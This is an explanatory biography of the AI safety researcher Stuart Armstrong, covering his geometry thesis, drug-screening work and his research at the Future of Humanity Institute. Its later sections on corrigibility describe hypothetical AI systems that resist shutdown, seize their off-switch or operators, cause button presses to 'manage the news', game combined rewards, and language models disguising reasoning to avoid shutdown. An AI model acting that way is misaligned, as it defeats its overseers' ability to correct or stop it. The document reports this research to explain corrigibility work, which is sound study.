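# Stuart Armstrong: from Oxford mathematics to the Future of Humanity Institute and Aligned AI

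## Who is Stuart Armstrong, and what did he do before working on AI?

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who works on the safety of artificial intelligence. He spent about a decade as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, then co-founded the company Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman. The OECD's profile, *Stuart Armstrong*, credits him with originating "value extrapolation", the idea that an AI should extend its goals sensibly to situations its training did not cover. He also worked with the AI company DeepMind on "interruptibility", which concerns AI systems that people can safely stop. That work drew more than 100 media articles, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan mentioned Armstrong's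 earlier interest in spreading between galaxies by taking apart the planet Mercury.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an Oxford University research centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 until 16 April 2024. Much of its work concerned existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers describe an AI system as an agent with a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A reward function is the numerical score that designers build an agent to maximise, or that an observer infers to explain its behaviour. For a cleaning robot, the reward might be a point for each clean room, and the policy is what the robot actually does when it meets dust or a closed door. Armstrong published much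 of his research on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, whose moderators reserve the latter for technical work on alignment.

### Education

Armstrong was born in Quebec in 1979, according to the podcaster Nikola Danaylov's *Stuart Armstrong* (2014). The evidence for his first degree is thin. AI Speakers Agency's *Dr. Stuart Armstrong*, a page written to sell bookings, says he took Parts I, II and III of the Mathematical Tripos at Cambridge, which would mean the full undergraduate course and the master's-level year after it. The biography in *Models of AI Safety*, the University of Saskatchewan's announcement of a talk he gave there, starts with his Oxford doctorate.

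Armstrong submitted his doctoral thesis from St Cross College, Oxford, in Trinity term 2006, with a grant from the EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and physical sciences. His supervisor was the geometer Nigel Hitchin. The title page gives the title as *Holonomy of Cartan Connections*. Oxford's online archive lists it as *Holonomy of Cartan collections* (2006), evidently by mistake, and Armstrong's later papers cite it as *Tractor Holonomy Classification for Projective and Conformal Structures*.

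### The thesis

The subject is differential geometry, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. Its central idea is easiest to see on a globe. An arrow starts at the North Pole, pointing down the Greenwich meridian. It slides, without turning, down that meridian to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator, and back up to the pole. It points south throughout the trip, so it arrives pointing down the meridian it has just climbed, at a right angle to its original direction. The curvature of the surface causes this change. On a flat sheet of paper, the arrow would return pointing the way it started. On a sphere of radius R, the angle equals the area inside the loop divided by R². This loop encloses an eighth of the sphere, or πR²/2, so the angle is π/2, or 90 degrees.

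Geometers call the rule for sliding arrows a connection. The holonomy group of a connection consists of all the changes that sliding an arrow around a loop can produce, and the holonomy algebra describes the infinitesimally small changes. The group contains every rotation on the sphere but only "no change" on the plane. Merkulov and Schwachhöfer, in *Classification of irreducible holonomies of torsion-free affine connections*, call the group one of the most informative characteristics of a connection. A small group indicates that the space has extra structure that a generic space lacks. For example, if every loop leaves some object unchanged, such as a particular direction, that object can be carried to every point of the space without contradiction.

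Armstrong (2006), in *Holonomy of Cartan Connections*, asked which holonomy algebras can occur in two geometries that keep less information than ordinary geometry. Conformal geometry keeps angles but not lengths, as a Mercator map does. Projective geometry keeps only the straightest paths, not the speed of travel along them. A map that draws every great circle as a straight line preserves the globe's projective geometry but badly distorts angles and distances.

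In both geometries, many different connections share the same angles, or the same straightest paths, so there is no single rule for sliding an arrow. The remedy goes back to Élie Cartan, who compared a curved space at each point with a perfectly symmetrical model. Armstrong used a more convenient version of Cartan's device, the Tractor connection. On a space of dimension n, it carries an enlarged arrow, with n + 1 components in the projective case and n + 2 in the conformal case. A correction term built from the curvature makes the result independent of the choice of ordinary connection.

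#### The cone construction

For projective geometry the thesis turns the question about enlarged arrows into one about ordinary arrows in a larger space. Take the n-dimensional space and attach to each point a line of positive numbers, which gives a "cone" of dimension n + 1. Call the new direction Q. Now define a connection on the cone: the rate of change of a field Y in the direction X is the old rate of change plus P(X, Y) times Q, where P is a tensor built from the Ricci curvature of the original space. (Ricci curvature is an average of the full curvature; roughly, it measures how a small cluster of points moving along straightest paths gains or loses volume.)

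In *Projective Holonomy II* (2006), a paper drawn from the thesis, Armstrong shows that this connection has the same holonomy as the Tractor connection below it. The cone is also Ricci-flat, meaning its Ricci curvature is zero, though it may still curve in other ways. Armstrong traces the cone through earlier work to T. Y. Thomas, who was developing these methods in the 1920s and 1930s.

For example, on a round sphere of radius 1, P(X, Y) is minus the ordinary dot product of X and Y, and the formula becomes the familiar one for a sphere in flat space, with Q pointing outwards from the centre. The cone over the sphere is the flat space around it, so carrying the enlarged arrow around any loop leaves it unchanged. In projective geometry, the sphere is therefore locally flat, which fits the fact that a map can show great circles as straight lines.

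After constructing the cone, Armstrong asked which holonomy algebras a Ricci-flat connection can have. Merkulov and Schwachhöfer had already listed the irreducible holonomies of torsion-free connections. "Irreducible" means that the loops leave no smaller family of directions fixed as a whole, and "torsion-free" rules out a kind of twisting, without which condition almost any group can occur. Armstrong removed from their list the families that do not allow a Ricci-flat connection, a question the thesis describes as new to the literature, and built examples for the rest. One method was to take products of spaces. For example, two round spheres are each projectively flat, but their product has the full rotation algebra as its projective holonomy.

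#### What it settled and what it left open

The projective result is a complete list of the irreducible cases, which fall into fifteen families. Ten of these belong to Einstein spaces, where the Ricci curvature is a constant multiple of the metric.

In the conformal case, the thesis gives a full classification for definite signature, where every nonzero vector has a positive squared length, as in ordinary space but not in spacetime. Either the holonomy is as large as possible, or the space has a special metric among those that give the same angles. If that metric is Einstein, Armstrong lists the possible groups, including the exceptional group G₂ in dimension 6. Otherwise, it splits locally into a product of two Einstein spaces. If these have dimensions l and n − l and Einstein constants a and b, then (n − l − 1)a = (1 − l)b. So when both spaces have dimension at least two and are not Ricci-flat,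 one has positive Ricci curvature and the other has negative.

In his introduction, Armstrong calls all this a limited success. The thesis has partial results on reducible projective holonomy but does not classify it, and it also leaves part of the conformal problem in indefinite signature unclassified. He attributed both gaps to the difficulty of controlling the geometry, without a metric, in the directions that the preserved structure leaves free. The conditions there become second-order, non-linear differential equations. Felipe Leitner, whom Armstrong thanks in the thesis for his help, had just proved the same conformal results by a different method.

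### The geometry papers

Most of the thesis also appeared as separate papers. *Definite signature conformal holonomy* (2006) contains the conformal classification. *Projective Holonomy I* (2006) describes what each kind of reduced holonomy implies about the underlying space. For example, the space is projectively Einstein exactly when the enlarged arrows have an unchanging metric. The chapter on Ricci-flat connections became *Ricci-Flat Holonomy*. That paper had a gap, the case of algebras related to Spin(10), which Armstrong filled in the 2008 *Addendum to "Ricci-flat holonomy"*.

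Armstrong also wrote papers that went beyond his thesis. In *Ambient connections realising conformal Tractor holonomy*, he and Leistner looked for an ordinary connection in a larger space, possibly with torsion, that would play the same role in conformal geometry as the cone does in projective geometry. *Free n-distributions* (2007) applied the same tools to another geometry, in which only n directions of motion are allowed at each point and combinations of them generate all the others.

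Armstrong's classifications are local, meaning that they hold on regions where the preserved structure behaves well and exclude the places where it degenerates. Čap, Gover and Hammerl (2011) later developed a general theory that covers those places in *Holonomy reductions of Cartan geometries and curved orbit decompositions*. They proved that a reduction of holonomy divides the whole space into separate pieces, each of which inherits its own geometry. Andreas Čap and Rod Gover had developed many of the techniques that Armstrong used in his thesis.

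### Vienna and InhibOx

After Oxford, Armstrong held a junior research fellowship at the Erwin Schrödinger Institute in Vienna, where he continued to work on geometry. According to his University of Saskatchewan biography, he went there straight after his doctorate, but AI Speakers Agency says he worked in between as a consultant researcher at a firm called IOpener. Vienna suited his specialism, since Čap had been releasing preprints through the institute on parabolic geometry, which includes conformal and projective geometry.

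In 2008 Armstrong left pure mathematics for InhibOx, a company doing computational drug research. Both biographies give that year, but one lists him as a "researcher" and the other as "Research Director". He worked on virtual screening, in which a computer searches a large library of molecules for those most likely to act on a biological target. In the version he worked on, the program reduces each molecule to a short list of numbers and ranks the library by similarity to a molecule already known to work, on the assumption that similar molecules tend to have similar effects.

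Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the numbers, and a geometer could help with that. An existing method, ultra-fast shape recognition, described a molecule by the distances of its atoms from a few reference points. This made it quick to compare molecules, because they didn't have to be aligned first. But mirror-image molecules have the same distances, so the method couldn't tell them apart, and a drug and its mirror image can behave very differently in the body. Armstrong, Morris and colleagues (2009) modified the method to distinguish the two in *Molecular similarity including chirality*.

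A year later, in *ElectroShape*, Armstrong, Morris and colleagues (2010) added electric charge as a fourth dimension alongside the three of space. They tested the method on the Directory of Useful Decoys, a standard collection that mixes active molecules with inactive lookalikes. According to their abstract, it nearly doubled the two earlier methods' enrichment ratio at 1%, which measures how concentrated active molecules are in the top 1% of the ranking.

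The work also exposed a fault in the test. The collection had assigned charges differently to the active molecules and to the decoys, so a method that used charge could have picked out the active molecules by that difference. Several corrected versions of the collection followed. ElectroShape was still in use in 2023, when a conference poster by Richard Cooper, one of its co-authors, used machine learning to estimate similarities between molecules under a five-dimensional version, which avoids computing every descriptor in advance.

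### The move to the study of the future

According to the Saskatchewan biography, Armstrong's post at FHI dates from 2011. But the institute's publications list includes his 2010 technical report *Utility Indifference*, so he was already writing on AI while the screening papers were coming out.

Armstrong discussed his move from hard science to futurism with Danaylov in May 2014. Two months earlier, in The Next Web's interview *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), he had argued for the importance of his new field, partly because it was neglected. He guessed that there were "more academic papers published on either dung beetles or Star Trek" than on existential risk, and contrasted the shortage of research with the attention given to far smaller dangers such as traffic accidents.

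Armstrong also argued that most disasters fall short of extinction. Even a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive, but a hostile AI that had killed 95% of humanity would soon kill the rest. He thought humanity had much to gain by avoiding the existential risks, and told Danaylov that if it did, "the future is probably going to be wonderful".

These reasons explain why somebody should study the subject better than they explain why a geometer with a job in drug discovery should do it. His description of the work partly explains that. He told The Next Web that he and his colleagues tried to break every question into the simplest possible terms, as if they had to program it into a computer, and that programming experience was very useful for this. In the abstract for his Saskatchewan talk, he wrote that ideas about superintelligence are easy to have, and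 that their quality and limits start to show only when someone turns them into models.

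## What did he study at the Future of Humanity Institute?

Sources date Armstrong's time at the institute differently. One biography lists him as a James Martin Research Fellow from 2011, while another lists a fellowship from 2020 to 2022. Both can be right if he held more than one post. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology, dates his arrival to September 2011.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI and directed it until it closed. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School, and it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bostrom's staff included the futurist Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord. Their research ranged from human enhancement to insurance risk. They were particularly interested in why we see no aliens and in what people can infer from their own existence, and Armstrong wrote about both.

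Armstrong left to co-found Aligned AI before Oxford closed the institute. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy". The *Timeline* instead links the closure to internal troubles in 2023, including a controversy over Bostrom.

### Past predictions of AI

In one of his first projects, Armstrong checked how well people forecast the arrival of AI. His co-author was Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Two researchers there, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

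Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, expected predicted dates for AI to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, but AI forecasters get almost no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", where progress follows from work and money, from "insight", where it depends on a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

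To compare the forecasts, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range or the median answer from a group of experts. The resulting dates varied widely, often by fifty years. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they counted as non-expert. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts added nothing to the guesses of amateurs.

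They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a half-joking claim that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The law fit the forecasts poorly, with only 12 of 55 falling within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts at AI Impacts, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. "Expert authority" was one of eight possible entries, and Armstrong and Sotala had read it as "expert". As a result, five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed that a miscommunication had changed the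 meaning of his coding. He added that Grace could catch the error only because he and Armstrong had shared their data.

Armstrong then redid the analysis with four new groups. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their forecasts, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He still saw a tendency to favour those years in every group but the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". Of the three groups with that tendency, the other AI researchers showed it least, and they put AI more than 75 years away in 23% of their forecasts. So the groups differ, contrary to the original paper, but that doesn't show which forecasts better.

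AI Impacts also cleaned the data, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Its staff removed duplicates, survey results and some entries that were not about general AI, and added a few forecasts, which left 65. The median date by Armstrong's method stayed at 2030. They found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait, which again counts against the Maes-Garreau law. They also questioned taking midpoints, because people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably don't mean dates fifty years apart.

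*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. In late 2026 forecasters still disagree about when AI will match human abilities, though several have recently moved their predictions to earlier dates.

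### The race to build AI

Several groups may compete to build AI first. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how such a race affects safety. In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

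Suppose one team has c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, and a more capable rival has c = 0.6 and s = 0.5. The first team scores 0.3 and the second 0.1, so the less capable team wins by being less careful. The chance of disaster is 80%, but it would have been 50% if the rival had won.

How careful a team chooses to be depends on what it stands to lose. The model gives a team a payoff of 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

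"Racing to the Precipice" then solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds risk, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

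With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and five each choose s = 0.2, so adding three competitors raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. In the two-team case, if the teams halve their enmity to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows all of them. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. A team has a reason to skimp on safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind.

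There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capabilities than only their own. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill counts for a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. Armstrong and colleagues still generally favoured mergers, joint projects and trust between teams.

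The main objection is to the subtraction c − s, which makes every precaution a handicap. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that developers may need some safety for their system to work in the real world. If so, cutting precautions would sometimes lose them the race. This matters most when μ is near zero, where every team in the model abandons safety completely. The paper also acknowledges other simplifications, such as equal enmity between all teams and exact knowledge of capabilities. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), appeared in *AI and Society*.

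Armstrong also wrote a paper with Sandberg and Bostrom, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), on how people might control and use an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions.

### Spreading between galaxies

Armstrong's best-known work with Sandberg starts from the Fermi paradox. If intelligent life is at all likely to arise, it has had ample time to fill the galaxy, yet nobody has seen any. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) extended the puzzle to other galaxies by working out how humanity could reach them. The paper made two assumptions about future technology, that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and that they will be able to automate any task.

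The first step is to collect energy with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors around a star. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the planet and launch the material into orbit round the Sun, where it becomes more collectors. These beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to turn into working collectors. Growth compounds, so the machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

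The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from local material. The paper sets its mass at 30 grams, on the grounds that an acorn weighing about a gram can build a solar-powered factory for more acorns. On arrival, the replicator builds a new swarm and sends probes to the stars of its galaxy.

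Most of a probe's mass is fuel for braking. The table gives the estimates for each braking method, assuming the swarm's whole output goes into the launch. The probe masses are for the 30-gram replicator, and the last column uses a 500-tonne replicator instead, the paper's upper limit.

| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Energy (joules) | Time to power the launch | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
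|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 9.05 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title refer only to the launch energy in the fusion case. The journeys would take up to billions of years. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which suits only the most distant targets.

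If humans could send probes to other galaxies, older civilisations could already have sent them to ours. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way by now from about 2.6 million galaxies, if they had left two billion years ago. For probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number is 388 million.

This makes several explanations for why we see no aliens harder to believe. If aliens prefer to stay at home, every faction of every civilisation in millions of galaxies must share that preference, since a single group could launch the probes. If civilisations destroy themselves, almost all of them must do so before launching probes. Armstrong and his co-author thought it good news for humanity that this explanation had become less likely. If intelligent life is extremely rare, it must be many orders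 of magnitude rarer than the absence of aliens from the Milky Way alone would suggest. The result barely weakens the idea that an early civilisation has already seeded the region with hidden probes.

Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about rockets and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so they planned 40 probes for each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. For the farthest galaxies, ten times as much dust would raise the number given by their formula from about 31 to several hundred trillion. They conceded that this would make it hard to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours.

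A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, suggests that if advanced life becomes much more common as the universe ages, humanity may be among the first one per cent of civilisations that will ever exist. Few others would then have had time to spread, which would make the paradox less puzzling.

### Sleeping Beauty and the value of copies

Reasoning of this kind raises the harder question of what people can conclude from finding themselves early, or from existing at all. Philosophers call reasoning from such facts anthropic, and often study it through the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is to decide what probability she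 should give to heads when she wakes.

"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) set the probability aside and asked what Beauty should do. He considered how much she should pay for a coupon, offered at each waking, that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

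On Sunday she can work out which price x she would want her later selves to accept, and commit to it. After heads she buys one coupon and loses x. After tails she buys two and gains 1 − x each time. If she cares about her selves' total gain, its expected value is ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy below £2/3. If she cares about their average gain, its expected value is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, so she should buy below £1/2.

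The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer. They agree about the coin and differ only in how they value their other selves. A selfish Beauty can bet either way, depending on whom she counts as herself. Armstrong extended the theory to agents who are not identical. These agents can adopt a shared assumption about how their decisions are linked, provided the assumption comes true when they all act on it.

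Vincent Conitzer drew a different lesson from such bets in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), where "de se" beliefs are beliefs about one's own place in the world. He showed that when payouts are added up, a thirder who considers only what her own choice causes always maximises her expected total, while a halfer sometimes fails to. This seems to favour the thirders, but adding up payouts also leads Armstrong's Beauty to pay £2/3, so he would reply that the bet already determines how much she values her other selves.

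Armstrong applied the theory to the Doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably die out soon, because otherwise people alive today would be improbably early among all humans. He concluded that the argument gives no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

### Writing for the public

In February 2014, MIRI released a short book about AI that it had commissioned Armstrong to write for general readers. *Smarter Than Us* (2014) argued that humans control the future because they are the cleverest species, and that building cleverer machines means giving up that control. People would therefore need to work out what they value precisely enough for a machine to act on it. MIRI's announcement of the book, *New eBook* (2014), emphasised that humans' control comes from intelligence rather than strength or weapons.

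That August, Armstrong (2014) made the same point in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* by contrasting people with chimpanzees. He wrote that human brains are not much bigger, yet humans number several billion and have industry, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand. He complained that the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, has every frightening quality except extreme intelligence, the one people should worry about. The comparison with chimpanzees shows how much a difference in intelligence can matter, but not that a more intelligent machine would have harmful goals.

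In a review quoted in the LessWrong thread *Smarter than us is out*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel praised the book's clarity but found some of its central ideas "highly unrealistic". He particularly doubted that moral philosophers could make AI safe by formalising human values. Armstrong kept working on the problem. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, his research at FHI came to include ways of giving an AI human values that people have only partly defined.

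## What did he contribute to AI alignment?

Armstrong worked first on corrigibility, and later on whether a machine can learn what people want by watching or asking them. An AI is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or switch it off. An AI that pursues a goal has a reason to resist this, because it is less likely to reach that goal if people switch it off or give it a different one.

### Utility indifference

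In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI surrounded by explosives, with an operator ready to detonate them if the AI turned against humanity. A clever enough AI would take control of the explosives or the operator. Armstrong looked for a way to remove its reason for doing so.

His method changes the AI's utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the AI values it. The designers make the explosion depend on a random event, such as a quantum measurement. They leave the AI's utility unchanged unless there is an explosion, in which case they add a correction. The correction equals the average utility of the worlds with the same history but no explosion, minus the average utility of the worlds with that history and an explosion. If the AI originally values carrying on at 100 and an explosion at 0, the correction is 100, so the AI now values both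 at 100.

Armstrong proved that, before the random event, such an AI makes the same decisions however likely an explosion is. If it turned against people, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan that ignores them is simpler.

The main attraction is that the designers can do this without understanding the AI's goals. But Armstrong listed weaknesses. Humans probably couldn't sort the possible worlds into the right groups, and it would be dangerous to leave that job to the AI. The calculation can break down by dividing zero by zero if the AI works out in advance how the random event will turn out. An AI that rewrites itself might also drop the correction, for example if somebody threatened to destroy every AI that had it.

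### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to an AI with a shutdown button. Armstrong was one of the four authors. The others were Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. They set five requirements for the AI's utility function:

1. The AI shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
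3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the reward is too low, the AI gains by keeping people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the AI gains by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing something so harmful that the programmers rush to press the button. Even a reward that is right at the start becomes too low or too high when the AI's prospects change.

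Soares and colleagues therefore used a variation on Armstrong's correction. Let N be the utility function for the normal goal and S the one that rewards shutting down. The AI takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

Here E is the expected value. The first term adds what the AI would have expected to gain without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. The two cases then have the same expected value, so the AI won't give up any value to change the chance of a press. If a press comes, the AI shuts down, because f(a) is already fixed and only S is left to maximise.

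The paper then showed that this design fails. Suppose the AI is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. One version stops the machines when someone presses the button (N = 100, S = 50). The other is slightly quicker to write but leaves them running (N = 101, S = −1,000). The correction cancels any loss in S, however large, so the AI values the first version at 100 and the second at 101, whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore chooses the second, which breaks the fourth requirement.

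The AI also has an incentive to "manage the news". In the paper's example, a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails, an average of 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The AI therefore builds the arm, as though this could prevent tails. In a more serious case, it might plan to do damage after every low-value outcome so that people shut it down.

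According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machinery but still makes an AI act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. They thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the news management problem, but concluded that nobody had yet solved even this small part of corrigibility.

Armstrong later extended the approach with Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University. Their 2017 paper, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people who wear them. A human checks only 1% of guests, and the robot loses a point if the check finds a wristband wrongly given or withheld. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Either reward alone produces sensible behaviour, but with both, the robot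 gives everyone a wristband so it can serve more drinks.

One of their solutions makes the drinks reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't change the answer to that question, so it goes back to judging each guest's age.

The problem remains open in later work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the earlier results by proving that an agent maximising a single stream of rewards can't meet all five requirements in every environment of a broad class, which includes options to shut down and to tamper with its own rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

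*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tried a different method, which lets the agent refuse any change of goal without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking changes in other ways. The agent's reward for each action is what it predicts it would earn under its original goal if it refused the change, plus a small bonus for accepting. It therefore acts as it would have anyway, but accepts the change. The method worked in simple grid worlds, and language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a shutdown much less often when a version of it was written into their prompts.

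### Safely interruptible agents

Agents that learn by trial and error raise a further difficulty, because they also learn from interruptions. Armstrong studied this with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, their 2016 paper, describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions give the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outside work more important.

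"Safely Interruptible Agents", a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, treats an interruption as part of the agent's behaviour instead of part of the task. During an interruption, the agent follows a fixed policy, such as standing still, as if it had chosen to. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy still tends towards what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

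A drawback of the definition is that pressing the button must sometimes have no effect at first, with the chance that it works rising towards certainty over time. If the button always worked, the agent might never explore some situations enough to learn from them.

Whether an algorithm meets the definition depends on how it estimates future rewards. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), the total reward they expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they move the relevant entry towards a new estimate:

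- **Q-learning:** r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the best of all possible next actions a′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Q-learning calculates its estimate as if the best action will follow, so a forced action doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, even when it is forced, so it learns to assign low values to states where people interrupt it.

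Orseau and Armstrong illustrated the danger with an example that has two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, one action pays 0.9 and keeps the agent there. Another pays 1 and leads to the second state, where the agent can keep earning 1 at every step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second state by forcing it to take an action that pays nothing, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move. A small change makes Sarsa safe too, by having it update its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

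They also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist interruption.

In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI welcomed the paper as a new angle on corrigibility. The abstract describes an operator pressing "the big red button", and the work drew the more than 100 media articles mentioned earlier. Its result is narrower than that image may suggest, because the paper assumes the button works and examines what an agent learns from its use.

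The guarantee also holds only in the long run and only for particular algorithms. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether it could extend to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. It also doesn't cover interruptions announced in advance, which people would want the agent to prepare for. Hudson adds that the approach has to leave the agent and the shutdown signal out of its description of the world. The approach therefore wouldn't cover an agent that understood it had an off switch.

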